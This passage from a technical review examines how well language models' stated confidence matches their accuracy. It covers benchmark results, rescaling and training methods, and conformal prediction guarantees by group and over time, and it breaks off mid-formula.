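The models' scores varied widely. Five of the fifteen scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and correctly stating 25% confidence, even though all five answered more than half the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, although it was among Google's newer models. Nearly all its stated confidence was either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and was only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

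A model's Brier score can also be compared with the score it would get by always stating its own average accuracy. Flash-Lite was right 55.3% of the time, so always stating 55.3% would have given it a score of 0.553 × 0.447, or 0.247. Its actual score of 0.367 is much worse, so a user would have been better off ignoring its stated confidence and assuming 55% every time. The same calculation gives 0.182 for Opus 4.6 and 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which actually scored 0.103. They tie because Gemini got more answers right, but Opus's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

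Opus 4.6 comes close to passing the "90% sure" test. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 points on average, and it was too low on all four kinds of question, which is safer than being too high. The gap at 90% could still be larger, because the average covers all levels of confidence. Flash-Lite's average gap was 34 points, so its "90% sure" deserves little trust.

Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning seemed to help too, since GPT-5 scored worst at its low-effort setting. However, its scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs, and the difference between standard and high effort was smaller than this variation. On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right much more often than one time in four. The answer options may have made some guesses more plausible than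 others.

The only human tester, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, scored about as well as the best two models. One person's result is a weak basis for comparing models with people. The questions are also unusual, are all multiple choice and in English, and are private, so outsiders cannot check them.

### Newer models and developers' reports

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's newer models, and DeepSeek Flash on the same 100 questions from TriviaQA. Each model gave a short answer and its confidence together. The researchers dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries, leaving 99 answers per model. DeepSeek got 90 right, with an ECE of 0.029, and Sonnet got 91 right, with an ECE of 0.048. Stated confidence also separated right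 answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet.

These are good results, but they are based on only nine mistakes by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. To compute the ECE, Meyer and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins of about ten answers each, so one more mistake would lower a bin's measured accuracy by about 10 points.

Marking errors can also make a model look overconfident, for example when a benchmark marks a correct answer wrong and the model was 95% confident in it. When the researchers checked every apparent mistake by hand, they found that automatic marking had rejected four correct answers from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. Some published calibration errors are therefore probably too high, especially for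 strong models, which make few real mistakes.

Meyer and colleagues then tested longer text. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each claim. Sonnet 5 compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of these by hand. That left 83 supported claims, five contradicted claims and 12 with inconclusive evidence.

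Mean confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the five contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 90%. Across the 88 claims that the evidence could settle, mean confidence was about 91%, and 94% of the claims were true. Confidence was therefore slightly too low on average, but a reader who saw 83% next to a false claim would have had little warning. The sample has only five false claims, too few to estimate how often they receive such high confidence.

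Developers seldom publish calibration figures, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes self-reported results on a related behaviour, abstention. On factual questions that it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, within the margin of error, and higher than every other Claude model's. These results do not measure calibration, because a model can choose well when to answer and still state 90% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time.

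### Small reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined three small open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. They sampled ten answers to each problem in a large mathematical set. Stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

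Qwen3-8B was right 59% of the time on eight sets of mathematical problems, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.344. If all of that error is overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 94%. On eight sets of questions from other areas, such as general knowledge and reading comprehension, it was right 45% of the time and the ECE was 0.469, which implies an average confidence of about 92% on the same assumption. When this model states 90% confidence, a user can expect it to be right about 60% of the time in mathematics and less than half the time elsewhere.

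Training a model to get more answers right does not fix poor calibration. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and rewarded only correct answers, its accuracy in mathematics rose to 64%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on the other subjects rose to 0.515.

### How wording changes the stated number

A model may state a different confidence in the same answer if the prompt is worded differently. Meyer and colleagues asked each model again about the same 99 answers. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct, and another asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from 100%. Compared with the models' original judgements of whether the answers were true, confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%, so a program that shows answers above that threshold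 and sends the rest to a person for checking would handle those answers differently because of the prompt alone.

No wording was best for both models. Rephrasing the question raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. The timing of the question also affected DeepSeek's calibration. DeepSeek was well calibrated when it gave its confidence along with the answer, but when the researchers used a second prompt to have it judge the finished answers, its mean confidence was 78%, although 91% of those answers were right.

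Rewording the instruction to answer seems to matter much less. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tried ten versions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", on eleven models, mostly from 2024. When the versions led to answers with the same meaning, the standard deviation of stated confidence across versions was only 1 to 2 points in two of their question sets, SciQ (science) and PopQA (general knowledge).

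Steady confidence can still be inaccurate, since a model that always states 95% is perfectly steady. On PopQA, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61. Xia and colleagues therefore also checked whether confidence changes when the answer does. They sampled ten answers to each question and found that confidence differed between answers with different meanings by only 3 to 7 points more than between answers with the same meaning. If a question has one right answer and a model gives 90% confidence to each of two different answers, at least one of those figures must be far too high, because the probabilities add up to 180%.

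A confidence measure can score well on calibration and discrimination even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated questions of every difficulty, from ones that a model always gets right to ones that it never does. They gave each answer a confidence equal to the model's success rate on that question, regardless of the answer itself. This confidence had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, both of which look good, but it would only help someone decide which questions to ask the model.

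### Rescaling on labelled answers

If a model's confidence is too high by a regular amount, a developer can correct it with a formula fitted to answers that people have already marked. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, use a common formula called Platt scaling:

$$c' = \sigma\bigl(a + b\,\text{logit}(c)\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence, $c'$ is the corrected one, and the developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the marked answers. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, 99% becomes 86%, 95% becomes 73% and 80% becomes 55%. If $b$ is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

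Rescaling can have a very large effect on calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it reduced the ECE of a combined confidence score from 0.428 to 0.028, while the AUROC stayed at 0.862.

There is good reason to doubt that this gain would carry over to other subjects. Xu and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each model and each set of problems, and they tested it on other problems from the same set. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B was right 76% of the time, and its ECE of 0.215 before rescaling implies an average stated confidence of about 97%, if all the error is overconfidence. On GSM-Hard, which has harder arithmetic problems, it was right only 35% of the time, but its average confidence was still about 95%. A formula that turns 97% into 76% would suit GSM8K but give confidence around 40 points too high on GSM-Hard, even though both sets test arithmetic.

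### Combining several stated confidences

Xu and colleagues propose DirEAG, a method that gives a model the same question with five prompts, which encourage attitudes from very cautious to very confident. The model produces an answer and a confidence for each prompt. DirEAG rescales each confidence to allow for the prompt that produced it, then adds up the confidence for each answer and sets aside some weight for the possibility that all the answers are wrong.

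Suppose three prompts lead to the answer 42, with rescaled confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two lead to 45, with 0.6 and 0.5. In a simple version that weights the prompts equally, 42 gets 2.4 and 45 gets 1.1. The five confidences fall short of 1 by a total of 1.5, and if half of that counts towards "none of these", that option gets 0.75. Adding a starting weight of 0.1 to each of the three options gives 2.5, 1.2 and 0.85, so 42 has 2.5/4.55, or 55%, of the total. Finally, Platt scaling turns this share into a probability. In the real method, the weights come from problems with known answers.

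Xu and colleagues tested three models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of arithmetic problems. With a single neutral prompt, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.14 to 0.77 across the nine combinations of model and problem set. Simply averaging the five confidences lowered the ECE in all nine combinations, to between 0.04 and 0.28, and DirEAG lowered it to between 0.02 and 0.06.

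Most of DirEAG's improvement in calibration came from agreement among the answers and from rescaling, and the stated confidence contributed little. Xu and colleagues also tested a version that ignored the stated confidence, counted how often each answer appeared, and then applied the final rescaling. It had a lower ECE than the full method in four of the nine combinations, though the full method had the better Brier score in six.

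Agreement between repeated answers is less helpful when a model repeats its mistakes. Meyer and colleagues asked each question three more times and averaged the stated confidence with the share of new answers that matched the original. DeepSeek's AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 and Sonnet's fell from 0.937 to 0.926, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. All three new answers matched the original for four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight, so averaging raised the confidence scores for those errors.

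The evidence does not show whether DirEAG's gain would hold in other subjects. DirEAG learns its weights from marked problems of one kind, and its final step is the same rescaling that would probably fail on harder problems. A plain average has no weights to relearn, so it may transfer better, but Xu and colleagues tested it only on arithmetic too.

### Training with a proper scoring rule

Developers can also train the model itself to state better confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Wang and colleagues describe a method called RLCR, which uses this reward:

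$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty for one answer. If the answer has a true probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last part, $p(1-p)$, does not depend on what the model states. The first part is zero when $c = p$ and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The table compares this rule with a penalty equal to the distance between $c$ and $z$, for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

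| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model does best under the distance rule by claiming to be certain of anything more likely than not. The Brier rule penalises overstating confidence as much as understating it by the same amount.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With the first term of the reward included, a model that states the true probability $p$ that its answer is right has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

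Training can only reward confidence values that the model states. Suppose a model states 95% in 99 out of 100 attempts at a question that it gets right half the time. Stating 50% would cut its expected penalty from 0.45 to 0.25, but it does this too rarely for training to reinforce it much. Wang and colleagues prove that the update to the model's preferences among confidence values shrinks in proportion to how rarely it states anything other than its most common value. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still used a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematical problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

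CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence, which is the average of that answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 that are right. If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the model's success rate. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it learns reasoning only from right ones.

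Training used only mathematical problems, so the other eight question sets test whether the gain carries over to other subjects. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.732 | 0.642 |
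| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

Part of the gain in calibration carried over to subjects other than mathematics. RLCR cut the calibration error by 58% in mathematics and by 34% in the other subjects, and applying CalibSFT first increased these reductions to 75% and 61%. Discrimination transferred less well. CalibSFT on its own made it slightly worse outside mathematics, and the best combination raised the AUROC there only from 0.657 to 0.713. Wang and colleagues also combined CalibSFT with four other forms of confidence training, and in every case the calibration error on other subjects was still between 0.17 and 0.19.

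An error of 17 to 19 points is much smaller than 47, but it is still too large for a user to treat "90% sure" as a 90% chance of being right. Training also requires access to the model's weights, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. The main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the same training would improve a leading model whose stated confidence is already within a few points of its accuracy.

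## Mathematical limits on guarantees for one person

Rescaling or retraining can make a model's confidence more accurate on the questions that developers test, but neither guarantees that it will stay accurate on new ones. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the correct one at a chosen rate, but only on average over all cases. No informative method can guarantee that rate for every individual without assumptions about the data, but some methods can guarantee it for groups.

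### Split conformal prediction

The standard practical version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a separate collection of past cases with known answers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the general procedure. For multiple-choice questions it works like this:

1. Score each past case by how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
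2. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new question, score every option in the same way. The set contains each option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 past questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score (0.9 × 20 = 18), which is the second-highest. If that score is 0.82, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.18. Suppose the new question asks for the capital of Australia. If the model gives Canberra 0.55, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.15 and Perth 0.05, the set is Canberra and Sydney. If the model had given Canberra 0.93, the set would have been Canberra alone, so a larger set means more uncertainty.

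The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new case, $Y_{n+1}$ its correct answer and $C$ the set. To see why it holds, add the score of the new question's correct answer to the 19 old scores. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. The set misses the correct answer only if that score is one of the two highest, and the chance of this is 2/20, or 10%. The argument works for any model, however poor, but a poor model will produce large sets.

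The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past and new cases is equally likely. This assumption fails if the past questions came from doctors and the new ones come from patients, or if a user moves on to harder topics.

Free text has no fixed list of options, so researchers have applied conformal prediction to a model's sampled answers (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026, *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*) or used it to remove doubtful claims from a reply (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024, *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*).

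### Coverage on average and for each person

The average guarantee is called marginal coverage, and like average calibration it can hide differences between groups. With groups A and B from the earlier example, overall coverage of 90% could mean 95% for A and 70% for B, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

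Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, found a milder imbalance in a spam filter. He set a target error rate of 5%, used 999 messages to find the threshold and 1,000 others to test it, and repeated this with eight random splits of the data. On average, the prediction sets missed the correct label for 5.75% of all messages, but the rate was 3.6% for genuine emails and 9.1% for spam.

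Conditional coverage would rule this out. In its strictest form, it requires

$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

Here $x$ is everything the system has on record about the case, such as the question and the user's age, job and history.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual

Vovk, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, proved that if a method has at least 90% coverage for every individual, whatever the data are like, then every possible answer must have at least a 90% chance of being in a person's set. This makes the method almost useless. For a question with four options, the set would contain at least 3.6 options on average. A method could achieve that without a model or any data by listing all four options 90% of the time and none the other 10%. For numerical predictions, such as blood pressure, the range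 would have infinite average length.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible worlds. Suppose a system has to predict which of four drugs will work best for a patient. It has 1,000 past cases, but the patient's record is so detailed that none of them matches it exactly. The second world differs only in having extra people with exactly this patient's record, who make up one case in a million, and one particular drug works best for all of them. That drug can be any of the four, even the one that seems least likely to work.

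In the second world, a method with individual coverage must include that drug in at least 90% of its sets for this record. But 1,000 past cases have at least a 99.9% chance of including none of the extra people, so the data would almost always look the same in both worlds. The method must therefore include the drug at least 89.9% of the time in the real world too. Making the extra people rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as one likes. The same argument applies to the other three drugs, so each must also be in at least 90% of the sets.

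Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, by the same proof, a method that is valid for every possible kind of data must give uninformative sets even for the simplest kind, unless the exact case is one that recurs. Such a method therefore cannot give small sets when the data are simple and large ones only when they are strange.

Recurring cases are an exception because the developer can calibrate on identical past cases. This could help with a question that thousands of people ask in the same words, but not much with a person's full history, which nobody else shares.

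A developer can also assume that people with similar records have similar outcomes, which rules out the second world. Barber and colleagues cite methods that, under such assumptions, approach the right coverage for each individual as the data grow. Good individual estimates are therefore possible, but they are only as reliable as the assumption. The data can't fully confirm it, because 1,000 past cases would almost never reveal the exception in the second world.

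The problem also affects confidence expressed as a single number. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating an individual's expected outcome. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the expected outcome is the probability that the answer is right for that person.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee might be possible, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude method is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 1% / 10%, or 10%, of its members. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can guarantee this with smaller sets than the crude one gives, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of people with nothing in common. They note that a patient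 would want accurate predictions for similar patients and would not care about such collections. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit which groups it covers.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

The simplest way to guarantee coverage for particular groups is to calibrate each one separately. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a threshold for each group from that group's past cases alone, so the usual coverage proof applies within each group.

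Suppose this gives a threshold of 0.70 for group A and 0.90 for group B, and the model gives users in both groups the same probabilities as before for the capital of Australia. A user in group A would get only Canberra, since the other cities have probabilities below 0.30. A user in group B would get Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, because the model has been less reliable on that group's past questions.

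When Vovk calibrated his spam filter separately for genuine email and spam, the error rates became 5.1% and 5.2%. However, the share of messages that received both labels rose slightly, from 0.4% to 1.2%.

Mondrian groups can't overlap, which is awkward because a user may be both a nurse and over 65. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow overlapping groups. They start from the fact that individual coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ is equivalent to

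$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(X_{n+1})\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\Bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 if it does not, and $f$ gives each case a weight. The formula gives marginal coverage if $f$ is 1 for everyone, and coverage among nurses if $f$ is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. No useful method can satisfy the formula for every possible $f$, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a family of functions that the developer chooses. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this as partially bypassing the impossibility result.

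For groups, their method replaces the single threshold with a sum. Everyone might start at 0.75, with 0.10 added for people over 65 and 0.15 subtracted for nurses, so a nurse over 65 would have a threshold of 0.70. The method chooses these amounts by minimising the pinball loss, which for 90% coverage is

$$\ell(\theta, S) = \begin{cases} 0.9\,(S-\theta) & \text{if } S \ge \theta \\ 0.1\,(\theta - S) & \text{if } S < \theta \end{cases}$$

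where $S$ is a case's score and $\theta$ its threshold. Raising the nurses' amount slightly adds 0.1 units of loss for every nurse whose score is below the threshold and saves 0.9 for every nurse whose score is above it. The loss is therefore lowest when about nine times as many scores are below the threshold as above it, which is 90% coverage. The same balance must hold for people over 65 and for every other group in the sum.

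The method also includes the new case in the fit, trying the score of each possible answer in turn, so that it treats new and past cases alike. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, an earlier method that left out the new case had noticeably low coverage when the number of adjustable amounts was 5% or 10% of the number of past cases.

Coverage in each group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$, and if the scores vary continuously it is at most

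$$1-\alpha + \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(G)}$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups and $P(G)$ is the group's share of users. With 20 groups and 10,000 past cases, coverage for a group with a 10% share is between 90% and 92%. For a group with a 1% share, the upper limit is above 100%, so its sets could be much larger than necessary. A version of the method that makes some borderline choices at random has coverage of exactly 90% in every group.

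These guarantees apply only to the listed groups. Coverage of 90% among nurses and among people over 65 does not ensure 90% among nurses over 65, unless the developer lists them as a group too. Ten yes-or-no traits give 20 groups if each group is defined by one trait, but 1,024 if each is defined by all ten. If 10,000 past cases were spread evenly over those 1,024 groups, each would have about ten.

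### Multicalibration

A similar approach works for confidence in a single answer. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires confidence to match accuracy at every level within each of the chosen groups, overlapping or not:

$$P\bigl(\text{answer is right} \mid \hat{p}(X) = p,\; X \in G\bigr) \approx p \quad \text{for every level } p \text{ and group } G$$

Here $\hat{p}(X)$ is the model's confidence. The approximation sign allows for a small tolerance that the developer sets, such as 2 points.

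Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement than multicalibration. It requires only that a model's average confidence match its accuracy within each group. Suppose a model answers nurses' questions with 90% confidence half the time and 50% confidence the other half, and 70% of the answers are right at both levels. Its average confidence is 70%, which equals its accuracy among nurses, so it meets this requirement for nurses. But it fails multicalibration, because 30% of the answers it gives nurses with 90% confidence are wrong.

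To achieve multicalibration, a developer searches the labelled cases for a group and confidence level where confidence differs from accuracy, and corrects the confidence there. For example, if answers to nurses at 80% confidence are right 90% of the time, the developer raises the confidence of those answers to 90%. Some of those nurses are over 65, so this may create a gap between confidence and accuracy for people over 65. The developer therefore rechecks every group and repeats the process until all the gaps are within the tolerance.

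Gibbs and colleagues compare their condition to multiaccuracy. Cherian and colleagues guarantee something closer to multicalibration for language models, but they note a formal difference. Multicalibration has to hold for the particular labelled cases the developer used, while their guarantee is an average over all the labelled cases the developer might have drawn.

### How many labelled cases a group needs

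Calibrating separately for each user requires a minimum number of labelled past answers. With eight past scores and a 90% target, the threshold would be in position ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. Even a threshold at the highest past score would miss too often, because the new score has a 1 in 9 chance (about 11%) of being the highest of the nine. Barber and colleagues treat the threshold as infinite in such cases, so the set contains every answer. A user with fewer than nine labelled past answers therefore gets no information from sets calibrated on those answers alone. The minimum is 19 answers for 95% coverage and 99 answers for 99% coverage.

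Nine cases are enough for a valid guarantee, but coverage may still be far from 90%. The guarantee averages over all the past cases the developer might have collected, whereas the threshold depends on the ones actually collected. If those happened to be easy, the threshold is too low and the sets miss the correct answer too often. The table applies a formula from Vovk to a 90% target, assuming independent cases and no tied scores.

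| Labelled cases in the group | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 13% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 8% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 2% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Almost none |

With 50 cases, coverage will typically be between about 86% and 94%, and the developer won't know the exact figure. Vovk suggests avoiding categories with fewer than about 100 cases. To get 100 cases from a group that makes up 1% of users, a developer would have to label around 10,000 cases chosen at random, or look for members of that group specifically.

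Overlapping groups can share data, but small groups still have weaker guarantees. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups that depend on the correct answer as well as the user, and gives an upper limit on the coverage error for a given set of labelled cases. With the same data and number of groups, halving a group's share doubles this limit.

### Choosing the group

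Every user belongs to many groups, and the probability that an answer is right can differ depending on which group is used to estimate it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a model has answered 400 questions from people over 65, 280 of them correctly (70%), and 200 from nurses, 180 of them correctly (90%). Twenty of the questions came from nurses over 65. All 20 of those answers could be right, or all 20 wrong, without changing either total. Both percentages are correct for their groups, but they don't limit how high or low the model's accuracy could be for nurses over 65.

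Counting the right answers among those 20 would give only a very imprecise figure for the narrower group. That group can be divided further, for example into nurses over 65 who ask about children's medicines, until only one person is left. A narrower group resembles the user more closely but provides less evidence, and mathematics alone doesn't determine how narrow the group should be.

Barber and colleagues propose finding the threshold for each sufficiently large group that the person belongs to and using the highest. This cautious rule protects all of those groups, but it tends to give large prediction sets to people who belong to many of them.

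Another option is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, instead of using fixed groups. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes how to do this around any chosen person. The guarantee applies to a new case drawn at random from that person's neighbourhood, but not to that exact person. A smaller neighbourhood makes the guarantee more specific to the person, but fewer past cases carry much weight. The developer must also decide what counts as similar. For example, two patients of the same age with the same illness might ask about it very differently.

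The best way to group users may depend on the question. If two groups ask for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Canberra" to both, it is right for both. Confidence of 85% for group A and 60% for group B would reflect the other questions those groups ask. Topic and difficulty are probably a better basis for grouping here than the user's identity. Age and medical history matter much more when users ask which drug will suit them.

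The developer should choose the groups before looking at the calibration results, because Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof for separate groups assumes that the choice does not depend on the calibration cases. A developer who tried many groupings and kept the one with the smallest sets would lose the guarantee.

### Updating from one user's feedback

A system can also adjust its sets as one person uses it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule that changes the target error rate after each answer:

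$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the long-run error rate the developer wants, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used for question $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The step size $\gamma$ controls how quickly the sets change. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that larger steps adapt faster but are less stable.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the rate from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next set is larger. Each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. After three misses in a row from the start, the rate is below zero and the next set contains every answer.

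Adding up the changes over $T$ questions gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

Gibbs and Candès prove that $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. In the example, the sets can miss at most 13% of the first 100 correct answers. After 1,900 questions, the miss rate must be within 1 percentage point of 10%.

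This guarantee applies to one person's own questions and does not need exchangeability, so it holds even if the user changes topics or the model gets worse. The scores used to build the sets can come from other users, so a new user does not need nine labelled answers before the system can return a useful set.

However, the guarantee is an average over time, so it does not apply to any particular question. If someone asks 90 questions about films and 10 about medicines, the sets could contain the correct answer to every film question and miss it for every medical one, and coverage would still be 90%. The rule can also reach its target with uninformative sets, because it includes every possible answer after enough misses and returns an empty set if the rate rises above 1.

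Later work has tried to improve coverage over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives short-term bounds that adapt to how fast the data change, though these need some assumptions about the scores. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) proves the same long-run guarantee for a version designed to react faster to changes in the data.

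For chatbots, the main obstacle is probably the feedback. After each question, the rule requires feedback on whether the set contained the correct answer, but people often ask because they don't know the answer. A thumbs-up shows that the user liked a reply, not that it was correct. If the system counts every answer without a complaint as a hit, unnoticed errors will make the sets smaller, and the 10% limit will apply only to the errors that the user reports.

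## Tests of calibration by group and topic

In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to free text with conformal factuality, which deletes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest are probably all true. Its guarantee holds only on average across questions. Other work from 2024 found that conformal factuality and ordinary calibration can both be much less accurate for answers on some topics and for answers about little-known people. Several methods now reduce those errors, but researchers have tested them by topic and by the person an answer describes, not by the person asking.

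### How conformal factuality works

The method needs a set of past answers in which every claim is already marked true or false. It then has five steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. For the frequency score, the model writes five more answers to the same question. Each one counts as 1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does not mention it, and the score is the average. A claim that three answers support and two leave out gets 0.6.
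3. For each past answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim.
4. The developer sorts these thresholds and picks one for new answers by the same rule as in split conformal prediction.
5. The system deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below this threshold.

Suppose a past answer has three true claims, with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. To remove both false claims, the threshold must be just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.4. If one of the false claims had scored 1.0, the threshold would have to remove every claim.

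With a target of 90%, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claims. The rest may contain one or more. An empty answer counts as a success because nothing in it is false, so a method can reach the target by deleting almost everything. The share of claims it keeps is therefore as important as its coverage.

Mohri and Hashimoto had marked claims for only 25 biographies, as Cherian and colleagues point out, which is far too few to compare groups.

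### Correcting confidence within groups

Instead of deleting claims, a developer can correct the confidence attached to each answer. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso and colleagues did this for groups of questions. Demographic data come with ready-made groups, but a question typed into a chatbot does not, so they created groups in two ways:

- Clustering: a program turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups questions with similar numbers. The model's original confidence also helps to determine the clusters.
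- Annotation: a language model answers questions about the prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. People can understand these groups more easily, but each new prompt requires extra calls to the model.

The correction loop follows the multicalibration procedure described earlier, with a rule for which gap to correct first. It rounds every confidence value to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and looks for the combination of group $g$ and confidence level $p$ with the largest value of

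$$P(S_{p,g})\,\Delta_{p,g}^2$$

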